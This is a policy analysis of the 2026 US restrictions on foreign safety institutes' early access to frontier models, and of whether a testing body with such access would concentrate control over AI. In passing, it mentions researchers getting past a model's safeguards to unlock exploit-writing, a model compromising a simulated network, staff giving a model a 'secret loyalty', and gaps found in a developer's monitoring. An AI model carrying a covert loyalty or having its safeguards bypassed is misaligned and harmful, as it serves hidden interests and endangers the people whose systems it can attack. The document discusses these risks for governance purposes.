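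Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose, although news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. A foreign safety body that tests models before launch would at best be one of those partners. It would have to wait for the American review to end, and it might need the government's approval to be included. So a company that followed the order closely might have kept a new model from AISI for several weeks even if nobody in Washington had mentioned AISI.

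### The export restriction on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 12 June, three days after it began offering Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

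The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the legal basis. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. He relied on two powers:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
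- An export regulation lets the department require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The letter covered foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented for controls on these grounds. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments must sign off on licence applications but not on such letters (S&P Global, 2026). A single department could therefore cut off foreign access to a model without warning.

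The department's power to do this is doubtful. The letter treated a foreigner's use of a model over the internet as an export, but in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department this power.

The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also objects that the export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, while someone who queries a model never sees its weights or source code. The department could reply that a user can copy a model's abilities by distillation. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the rules exempt finished software from the same provision, even though skilled people can work out its source code. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the letter on 23 June.

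These doubts would protect a safety body only if it had no more than API access. The essay accepts that giving a foreigner access to the weights is probably a release of technology, even in the United States. A Canadian or Indian evaluator who worked with the weights in a Californian office might therefore need an export licence. The government's legal case for blocking access grows stronger as the safety body negotiates deeper access.

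The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, and certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, the department lifted the restrictions on both models, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. But only a group of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the company was still discussing international partners with the government. The European Union had been offered Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but lost it within days and was still asking for access on 1 July.

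The Commerce Department can also withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. When a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools" to limit a model's spread if they ignored the voluntary process.

### Partner lists and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had already complied with a request by limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 government-approved customers on 26 June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026). OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

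Three weeks later, on 17 July, CNBC reported that the government would have to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, citing two people familiar with the matter. Both programmes give selected organisations early access to models with strong cyber skills. The White House disputed the report, and an official said that it does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* contrasts this denial with what happened to Anthropic in June. The two accounts may be compatible, since a company can be legally free to ignore the government's view of its list but still think it unwise to do so.

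On 4 August, officials briefed a handful of companies on the review framework the executive order had called for, and told them the government would not publish it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reports that federal agencies had been sued over the secrecy by 3 September.

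This difficulty is worse for a foreign safety body. If it does not know which models the framework covers or when a review ends, it cannot plan its own tests. It also cannot easily tell whether a company that withholds a model is following the framework or using it as an excuse.

### How AISI lost its early access and regained it

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from its pre-release tests, and similar American bodies got access. British officials told the *Financial Times* that the exclusion pointed to a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

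AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave a calmer account in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee. He wrote that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Because OpenAI, also a leading American developer, was still sharing its newest model, AISI's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 could have looked like a decision by Anthropic alone.

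Then, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic had already written in its launch announcement for Mythos 5.1 that it was coordinating with Washington to expand access to domestic and international partners.

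A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official justified the request by saying "Because they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by Business Standard, the aim was instead to make sure the models themselves were secure. AISI could have helped officials check the models, but it would have had no way to shorten a delay meant for repairing American systems.

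The official's statement about every new model is also hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American officials had already finished reviewing Astra by then. If they had, an American review that ends early enough need not prevent AISI from testing a model.

The report came out the week Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was at the United Nations promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety. His government played down the effect and said the two countries were working closely together.

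On 11 October, *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says that AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The explanations for the reversal come from the British side. *The Telegraph* credited private lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. According to NDTV Profit, Narayan credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III. Neither account explains why the security concern had gone away. American officials may have finished their review or decided that the dispute with Britain was not worth the trouble.

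The reversal removed the government's objection but did not oblige any company to share a model. Narayan said that a country in Britain's position has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". No further interruption had become public by early December. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra that month, though this alone does not prove it had the model before release.

Only one of the American steps in 2026 was a legal order to a company:

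| Date | What the US government did | Legal basis | Could the company lawfully refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Invited developers to submit models for review | Executive order | Yes |
| 12 June | Required a licence for any foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations | No, unless a court overturned the letter |
| Late June | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers | No binding order announced | Apparently yes |
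| July | Reportedly required its approval for partner lists | None announced | Yes, according to the White House |
| 4 August | Briefed companies on the review framework | Executive order | Yes |
| September | Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI | None announced | Apparently yes |

The later requests probably worked because of the June letter. A company that had seen the government take two models off the market was unlikely to refuse a request.

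### When a national tester stops publishing

A government may also stop its testing institute from publishing results that a body without access to a model could have used. In June, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that White House officials had told CAISI, the American testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the executive order into effect (carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). The sources named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, among the officials responsible. CAISI kept testing models internally. The White House also had it take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

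The halt lasted well beyond the 60 days the order allowed for designing the framework. In November, the Associated Press (AP) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). La Nación's fuller text, under the same title, confirms that CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or soften findings, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

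If CAISI said nothing about a model, a body that relied on it would have trouble knowing why. The model might have passed, it might have failed and officials were keeping the result secret, or CAISI might never have tested it. The body also could not work out the reason from old results, because a new model may have abilities that the last one lacked.

OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI discovered but none that CAISI discovered, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI may have found nothing new, or the companies may not have been free to say what it found.

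A safety body that wants another institute's results should therefore ask for them test by test, with the method and raw scores, as soon as each test ends. It would then keep whatever it had received before a government stopped the sharing. It could also ask the developer for permission to see the results, but that would not help if the government classified them. The executive order makes classification more likely, since it calls for a classified process and provides for sharing assessments with AI developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

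### The American security argument

The US government has a serious reason to see powerful models first. According to Mayer Brown, researchers had reportedly found a way past the safeguards, which opened up cyber abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Lutnick's letter raised the concern that Chinese and Russian intelligence services could use the models. A government that tests a model first can repair its own systems before more people have the means to attack them. Each additional organisation with access is also another place where a spy might steal a password, and a tester like AISI may receive a version with some safeguards turned off.

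Mayer Brown is sceptical of the legal reasoning but accepts that the public record gives the fear of foreign intelligence services some factual basis. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, has said that the AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. His claim strengthens the case for caution, but it also means that keeping a model inside an American company does not make it safe.

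Critics questioned whether the danger in June justified shutting down two models. Anthropic said the government's demonstration of a way past Fable's safeguards revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Fable by Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers, and found no risk beyond those already present in other public models, including Chinese ones. These objections count against that decision, but they do not show that a government should never see a model before its allies do.

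The argument for keeping models from AISI in particular is weaker. AISI belongs to a close ally, has staff with security clearance, and can test a model on the developer's servers without holding a copy. Anthropic had planned to give Mythos to another 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and it is hard to see why AISI would be a greater risk than all of them. AISI also finds flaws that the companies then fix, which makes the models safer for American users too.

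### Objections from Chatham House and Brookings

*The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, objects to the unpredictability of US policy. Within a month, the government introduced a voluntary review, banned two models for foreigners, partly lifted the ban and then dropped it. The article also argues that restrictions just before release do nothing to slow the development of more powerful models, and that restrictions on valuable technology never fully stop its spread. They also shut out allies and foreign safety institutes, leaving less shared evidence and trust to draw on if AI contributes to a global crisis such as a financial crash.

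In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Brookings Institution), Kerry (2026) argues that the ban also hurt American interests. The US government wants other countries to adopt American AI, but a country that has seen access disappear overnight has reason to build its own. Kerry counts 46 countries that were already publicly funding about 135 such projects.

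Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American surveillance. He recalls that European governments lost trust in American technology companies and did not fully regain it even after the Obama administration's reforms. He wants Congress to pass a law on AI and Washington to review leading models through the international network of safety institutes.

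The damage from June may not last as long as the damage in Kerry's comparison, because the restrictions ended within weeks and no other country could immediately offer equivalent models. Chatham House's point about evidence is more relevant to safety testing. Two months after Chatham House warned about foreign institutes losing access, AISI had no chance to test Mythos 5.1 before its launch, and CAISI was publishing nothing that could replace AISI's findings.

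### What would have helped in September

An international body would want its members' governments to agree to access, especially the governments of countries where developers are based. An ordinary memorandum would probably not have been enough in September. CAISI and AISI already had one that covered research and model testing, and the White House made its request anyway. The request also came from outside the department that CAISI belongs to, so the body would need a promise that binds security officials as well.

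The exemption of 26 June is a better model, because it named trusted partners and covered their foreign employees. A safety body could ask in advance for a similar letter that also promised written reasons if the government ever withdrew it. Anthropic and OpenAI could have cited such a letter when the request arrived in September. A determined president could still have blocked access, but AISI would at least have known why it was not getting Mythos 5.1.

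A fixed review period would have helped only if it was short or started early. The executive order's limit is 30 days. If the 30 days had started when Mythos 5.1 launched on 1 September, they would have ended on 1 October, ten days before the reported reversal. For the models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September, they would have ended on 22 October, eleven days after the reversal. A seven-day limit would have ended on 8 and 29 September, but AISI would still have received the models after launch, too late to find a danger before customers did.

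The time limit should therefore start when the home government receives the model, well before release, and the safety body should get access automatically unless the government objects in writing. The government and the body could also test the model at the same time. If a 30-day American review came first and the body then took the 20 working days that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate, a company would wait about 58 days, compared with 30 if both started together. But a government that wants to repair its own systems before any foreigner sees the model would not agree to simultaneous testing.

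Working with developers in several countries would have given AISI other models to test in September, but none would have replaced Mythos 5.1. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had released Kimi K3 in July, and it matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Testing Kimi K3, or any open-weight model that a body can download without permission, would still have revealed very little about Mythos 5.1. A laboratory's location also does not settle which government controls it. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, and its models were among those that AISI reportedly needed the US government's agreement to test.

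With more home governments involved, more of them could also block access, since Beijing could withhold a Chinese model just as Washington blocked access to an American one. The main benefit would be a stronger bargaining position. If the body had access to strong models from two or three countries, a government that withheld its own companies' models would no longer stop most of the body's work and would have to explain why only its companies' models had gone untested. No body had that bargaining position in September, because most of the leading developers were American.

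## Whether access would concentrate control over AI

A safety body with several testing agreements would see more unreleased models than any one developer does. Whether that would give it too much power depends on what it could control.

### Four kinds of control

Control over AI can mean deciding who learns what a model can do (knowledge), who may run it and for what purpose (use), whether and when other people get it (release), or which models anyone trains and how (development).

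Knowledge of a model's weaknesses, authority over its release and use, possession of its weights, and the ability to train a better one often belong to different people. AISI can learn of a model's weaknesses before the public does, but it has no power to delay the launch. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department decided who could use two models that it had not built. A thief with a copy of a model's weights could run or publish the model without knowing how to train a better one.

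Control over release includes two powers, and having one does not confer the other. A regulator with a veto can block a launch, while a body that holds the weights can publish the model, deliberately or through a leak. The power to publish is more dangerous in the wrong hands, because a company can launch a blocked model later but nobody can take back published weights.

Governments can control AI development without access to any model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the countries controlling the chip supply sell advanced AI chips only to countries whose rules an international agency has certified. The agency could then shut a country out of frontier AI by refusing certification, without testing a model. The paper also describes chips that would start a frontier training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically,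 which would give each party a veto.

### The worry, premise by premise

The argument that access would concentrate control has four premises:

- The body has access to several frontier models.
- That access gives it power to act.
- Whoever controls the body can use that power.
- Nothing of equal strength checks them.

A successful safety body would have access to several models. But if its staff query each model on the developer's servers for a few weeks, it may have access to only one or two unreleased models at a time. If it instead kept copies, and five developers each supplied two models a year, it would have ten after a year.

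Even brief access to a frontier model gives a tester some power to act. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's simulated company network at a median cost of $168 a run. A dishonest tester using a model without safeguards might break into a real company over a weekend, although real networks may have better defences and people monitoring them.

Other kinds of power, such as the ability to do years of research in a month, depend on running many copies of a model at once. A body with AISI's budget could run perhaps 160 copies of a large model, far fewer than a leading developer could. So a body that held every developer's weights could do serious harm with one attack, but it could not match the developers' output.

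Test results are also useful to people with bad intentions. A tester may be the first outsider to learn which software flaws a model can exploit, or that a company's next product is disappointing. Even without access to the model, a spy agency could use the flaws, and a trader could bet against the company's shares.

Where the models are kept determines whether someone who took over the body could use its power. If they stay with the developers, a corrupt director needs each developer to keep the body's account open, so the takeover works only while it stays secret. If the weights are on the body's own machines, the host government could seize those machines, and the developers could do little about it.

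Staff might refuse to help, which is a real obstacle while large models need engineers to run them but will be a smaller one if AI agents take over that work. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, raises the related danger of "secret loyalties", where a model covertly serves one person or group. The staff who train the model that the public uses could give it a secret loyalty. A tester with permission to fine-tune the model could do so only in an altered version that the public never uses, and a tester who can only query it could not do so at all.

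The body would also face strong checks as long as it only tested models. The developers would have the same models and far more chips, and their home governments could cut off access, as the United States did twice in 2026. These checks work less well once the body has copies, because a developer that still has the original cannot recover a stolen copy. In some plans for joint development, members would deliberately prevent an equal rival by stopping everyone else from training comparable models. The concentration argument is therefore sound against a project with a monopoly on frontier training, partly sound against a body that stores weights, and weak against one that only visits developers to test their models.

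### Three designs compared

| Design | Knowledge | Use | Release | Development | What a thief would get | What a takeover would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on developers' premises | Shared with each developer | Brief and supervised | None, unless a law adds a veto | None | Results, test questions and unrepaired flaws | Power to hide or slant findings until developers withdraw |
| Stores copies of weights | As deep as its staff can manage | Any stored model, as far as its chips allow | Can publish a model but not block one | Can alter its copies | Several companies' models at once | The same models, with machines to run them |
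| Trains its own frontier model | Held by the project | Decided by the project | Decided by the project | Its own model, and other people's if members ban rivals | One model, and perhaps the method behind it | The model, the method, and the staff and chips to build the next one |

If the body stored copies of the models, thieves would have a second place to steal each one from, and a single theft could take every developer's model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of having their newest model stolen in a year.

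- On average, thieves take 0.25 models a year (5 × 0.05). The chance that they take all five is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million.
- A body then stores copies of all five, and has its own 5 per cent chance of a theft that takes everything. The chance of losing a given model rises to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent, and the average to about 0.49 models a year.
- The chance of losing all five in the same year rises to about 5 per cent.

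A stolen model might keep a thief ahead of open-weight models for only about half a year, since that is roughly how far they trail closed models on AISI's cyber tasks. The body could reduce the loss further by deleting each copy soon after the model's release. It has little scientific reason to keep copies, because it can run most analyses on the developer's machines. The main benefit of keeping a copy is that the developer could not withdraw the model after a bad result.

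It is harder to say whether one large training project would be safer from theft than several companies. According to Forethought, it would have fewer security systems to defend and could get more government help, but it would attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies would have had. Forethought guesses that fewer thieves would succeed, but is less hopeful about keeping out China, which has the skill and would have an even stronger motive.

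Companies are not a very secure alternative. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. That level is meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and the higher levels are meant to stop attacks by states.

### Why access might spread control instead

Developers know the most about their own models and largely decide what everyone else learns about them. A testing body would weaken their control over this information. Forethought objects to a single development project partly because it would leave fewer outsiders with the skill and motive to expose malpractice. A body that visits several developers would create more of these outsiders. METR and Redwood, for example, found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring that customers could not have seen, and they gained no say over what OpenAI trains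 or sells.

Belfield makes a broader case for shared control. He compares frontier projects run by private companies, by a single government, and by the United States with its allies and leading companies, ranking them on seven properties. The allied project ranks first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding harmful races and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility.

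Belfield argues that private companies would make decisions for all of humanity under pressure to sell products quickly. A single government might use advanced AI to undermine democracy at home, and its rivals might respond by starting a race or threatening war. Several elected governments could check one another and would find it easier to show that their intentions were peaceful.

The rankings are Belfield's own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an open debate. They do not show how far apart the options are. If the allied project is only slightly safer but very unlikely to happen, it is a poor reason to delay regulating existing companies.

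Control can be shared and still be concentrated. Ten governments that run one project may restrain each other, but to everyone outside it they are a single centre of power. If their project replaced five companies, more people would take part in each decision, but fewer organisations would make decisions independently. A testing body avoids this trade-off because the companies continue to make separate models.

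### Plans for multinational development

The joint project that Abecassis and colleagues propose would create an additional centre of power. It is intended for "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power but not enough to stay at the frontier on their own. If these countries rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can cut off the service, keep the best abilities for itself or copy sensitive data, but if they limit their use to stay independent, they may fall behind economically and militarily. The project would give them a model that no foreign government could withdraw.

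Abecassis and colleagues add in an endnote that joint ownership should make technology harder to hoard. A single state has few internal reasons to share access, whereas members with different interests would struggle to agree on a total ban. This is plausible for countries friendly with at least one member, but less so for a country that all the members distrust.

The blueprint also proposes appointed leaders who can make decisions without lengthy negotiation. That would help the project keep up with companies, but slow consensus is one safeguard against a leader misusing a project. Members would gain independence from foreign models but would still depend largely on American firms for chips.

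Belfield would instead have the United States lead. He compares his proposed partnership to the F-35 fighter programme, which allies joined at one of three levels depending on their contribution. A country's level affected how much technology it received and when it got its aircraft. The allies have some bargaining power because Dutch, Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean companies are essential to the chip supply chain. They could threaten to build a rival project, but Belfield doubts they would do so, because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence. He rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has military uses and the risk of espionage is too high.

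The most detailed plan is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than human experts. The plan is called "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project.

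The United States would own 52 per cent, and the other founders would together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that follow the rules, and governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would depend on ownership, so the United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

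The two-thirds vote may be a weaker check than it looks, because companies can buy shares but cannot vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, countries would hold the other 77 per cent. If only the countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 per cent, just above two-thirds. The only check left would be the need for the founders' agreement. But the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the same note, omits this and requires only two-thirds of the vote share.

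The original Intelsat also eventually had competitors that dissatisfied customers could turn to, a safeguard that this plan would remove by banning rival training. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Intelsat began to face competition from national satellite systems in the 1970s, and later from regional systems and fibre-optic cables. It became a private company in 2001.

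Forethought's 2024 paper says that merging Western development into one project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it calls the question very unclear. Forethought's 2026 note, however, tentatively prefers an international project to the realistic alternatives. Its author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems behave as intended. The note also distinguishes projects to build AGI from standards agencies and safety research projects, so its arguments about monopoly do not automatically apply to a body that only tests AI systems.

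### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States proposed putting another dangerous technology, atomic energy, under international control. That March, a committee led by David Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, called for an Atomic Development Authority. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, explains that the authority would have controlled the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. The United States would have given up its atomic bombs once the controls were in place.

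The committee rejected a system of inspectors as too weak. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee feared that inspectors would not know enough to recognise new threats. It deliberately concentrated control over development because it thought national rivalry was more dangerous. Its plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, so it needed the Soviet Union to cooperate.

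President Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to turn the report into an American proposal. Baruch added penalties for countries that broke the rules and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. He presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 as a choice "between the quick [the living] and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

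The plan failed mainly because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over who should give up power first. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and accept the controls while the United States still had the only bombs, in return for an American promise to disarm later. Soviet leaders feared that this would preserve the American monopoly and wanted a ban on the weapons first. They also refused to give up their veto. The Soviet Union declined to endorse the plan in December 1946, and further talks achieved nothing before it tested its own bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a weaker body, was founded in 1957.

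Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude from this history in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". The same caution applies to the AI executives who called for an international body in 2026, since endorsing one publicly required little of them.

A testing body would avoid the dispute over timing, because nobody would have to give up a model before anyone else. But the committee's complaint about inspectors applies to it too, since testers who do no research of their own may miss a danger that nobody has described yet. Experiments on open-weight models and small models trained for the purpose would help, and the body wouldn't have to build a frontier system to run them.

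The comparison also has limits, because an authority can weigh uranium but cannot easily count copies of a model. Any Baruch Plan for AI would probably focus on chips, which are more like uranium and in one respect easier to control. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while the goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

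### Countries left out

Wealthy countries would found Forethought's project, and its author admits that this would be unjust to most of the world. Countries that stopped training frontier models would receive cheap but restricted API access, a share of the profits and a promise that the members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

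Only 10 per cent of the equity is reserved for these countries, half to be divided equally among them and half according to population. India has about 18 per cent of the world's people, so it would receive roughly 0.9 per cent of the equity if every country qualified. A board seat requires more than 1 per cent of the investment, so India would have to buy shares to get one.

Outsiders would have a lot to lose. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought considers whether AI systems could improve AI so quickly that the first AGI project becomes a world government in practice. It concludes that the arrangements should be temporary, and that outsiders should receive large benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty. It is hard to see who could enforce those guarantees against such a project.

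A testing body would threaten excluded countries much less, but it could still affect which models they can use. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models concentrates power. Most countries cannot train a large model, but many can download one and adapt it to their languages and laws. If they lost that option, they would have to send their data to a few foreign companies or look for models in places where nobody supervises their use. A safety body that persuaded a developer not to publish a model's weights might prevent a disaster, but it would leave the developer in control of who uses it.

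Gomes supports the claim about evasion with two examples. By December 2025, the US Justice Department had broken up a network that had smuggled at least $160m of restricted Nvidia chips. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools. These examples show that some people get round restrictions, but not that restrictions cause more harm than they prevent. Office workers who ignore company rules are also a poor guide to how governments would act.

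Even so, a safety body should count the loss of access as a harm when it recommends withholding an open-weight model. It could compare the model with those already available for download, since withholding one that adds no new danger would protect nobody. It could also let non-members propose tests and receive warnings, since the existing network of institutes has only one African member and does not include India or China.

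### Remedies and their weaknesses

The body's charter could forbid it to sell or deploy the models it tests, or to run them for a member's army or police. For a project that develops AI, Forethought suggests also limiting its right to make money, buy advertisements, invest in the media or lobby politicians. But it warns that such rules are "easier to go back on" than competition, because a project may lose nothing by breaking its charter, whereas companies lose business if they ignore their competitors. The rules would also be harder to enforce against a more powerful project. A testing body is easier to hold to its rules because developers can respond to a breach by closing its accounts.

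A ban on deployment also leaves some difficult cases unresolved. For example, a model under test may find an unknown flaw in widely used software, and a member's spy agency may ask for details of it before anyone fixes it. The charter could require the testers to tell the software's maker first, though members with strong cyber forces would probably resist this rule.

The body could also log every use of an unprotected model and require two people to approve each run. Logs discourage misuse and help investigators afterwards, but someone has to read them. If the developer reads them, it learns the test questions. An independent third party could keep the logs encrypted and open them only after a complaint.

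Limits on how much the body could use a model would prevent large-scale use but not a single attack. If the body's allowance covered 100 runs of a test like AISI's simulated network attack, one real attack of the same length would use 1 per cent of it.

If the body stores weights, it can split the key to them among several holders. Forethought suggests in its footnotes using Shamir's Secret Sharing, which lets a chosen number of the parts recover the key. In a simple version for three holders, the key is the point where a straight line crosses an axis, and each person receives a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the key, while one point alone reveals nothing because countless lines pass through it. Forethought's plan requires six of the nine founders, so it would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

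Split custody mainly protects weights in storage. Chips normally need the complete weights to run a model, so whoever controls the data centre may be able to copy them then. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches, but it doubts that the United States would accept them. Under its milder alternative, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. The key-sharing rule lets any four founders lock out the other five, even in an emergency. A safety body could make one share essential and give it to the model's developer, but the developer could then block a test it disliked.

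Having several testers in different countries would make it harder to hide a result, since another tester might publish it, but it would also give thieves more targets. If four testers each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 3.9 per cent. To reduce the risk, all four could have query access to each model while only one worked with its internals, with the testers taking turns from one model to the next.

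Shared voting protects small members only if the voting rules suit the decision. With one vote per country, the country where most developers are based could be outvoted every time, and it might respond by blocking access. Votes based on contributions would give control to the largest funder. A simple majority might be enough to approve the budget, while storing model weights or giving the body new powers might require a much larger one. Members should not vote on individual findings, because each would be tempted to protect its own companies.

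Publishing findings is the most direct remedy for concentrated knowledge, but it does not affect who controls the use or development of AI, and some details would help criminals. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it. A safety body could adopt a similar deadline and publish at least the method, the overall result and the reason for any omission. These terms would have to be in its agreements from the start, because a government can stop a tester from publishing, as the White House reportedly did with CAISI.
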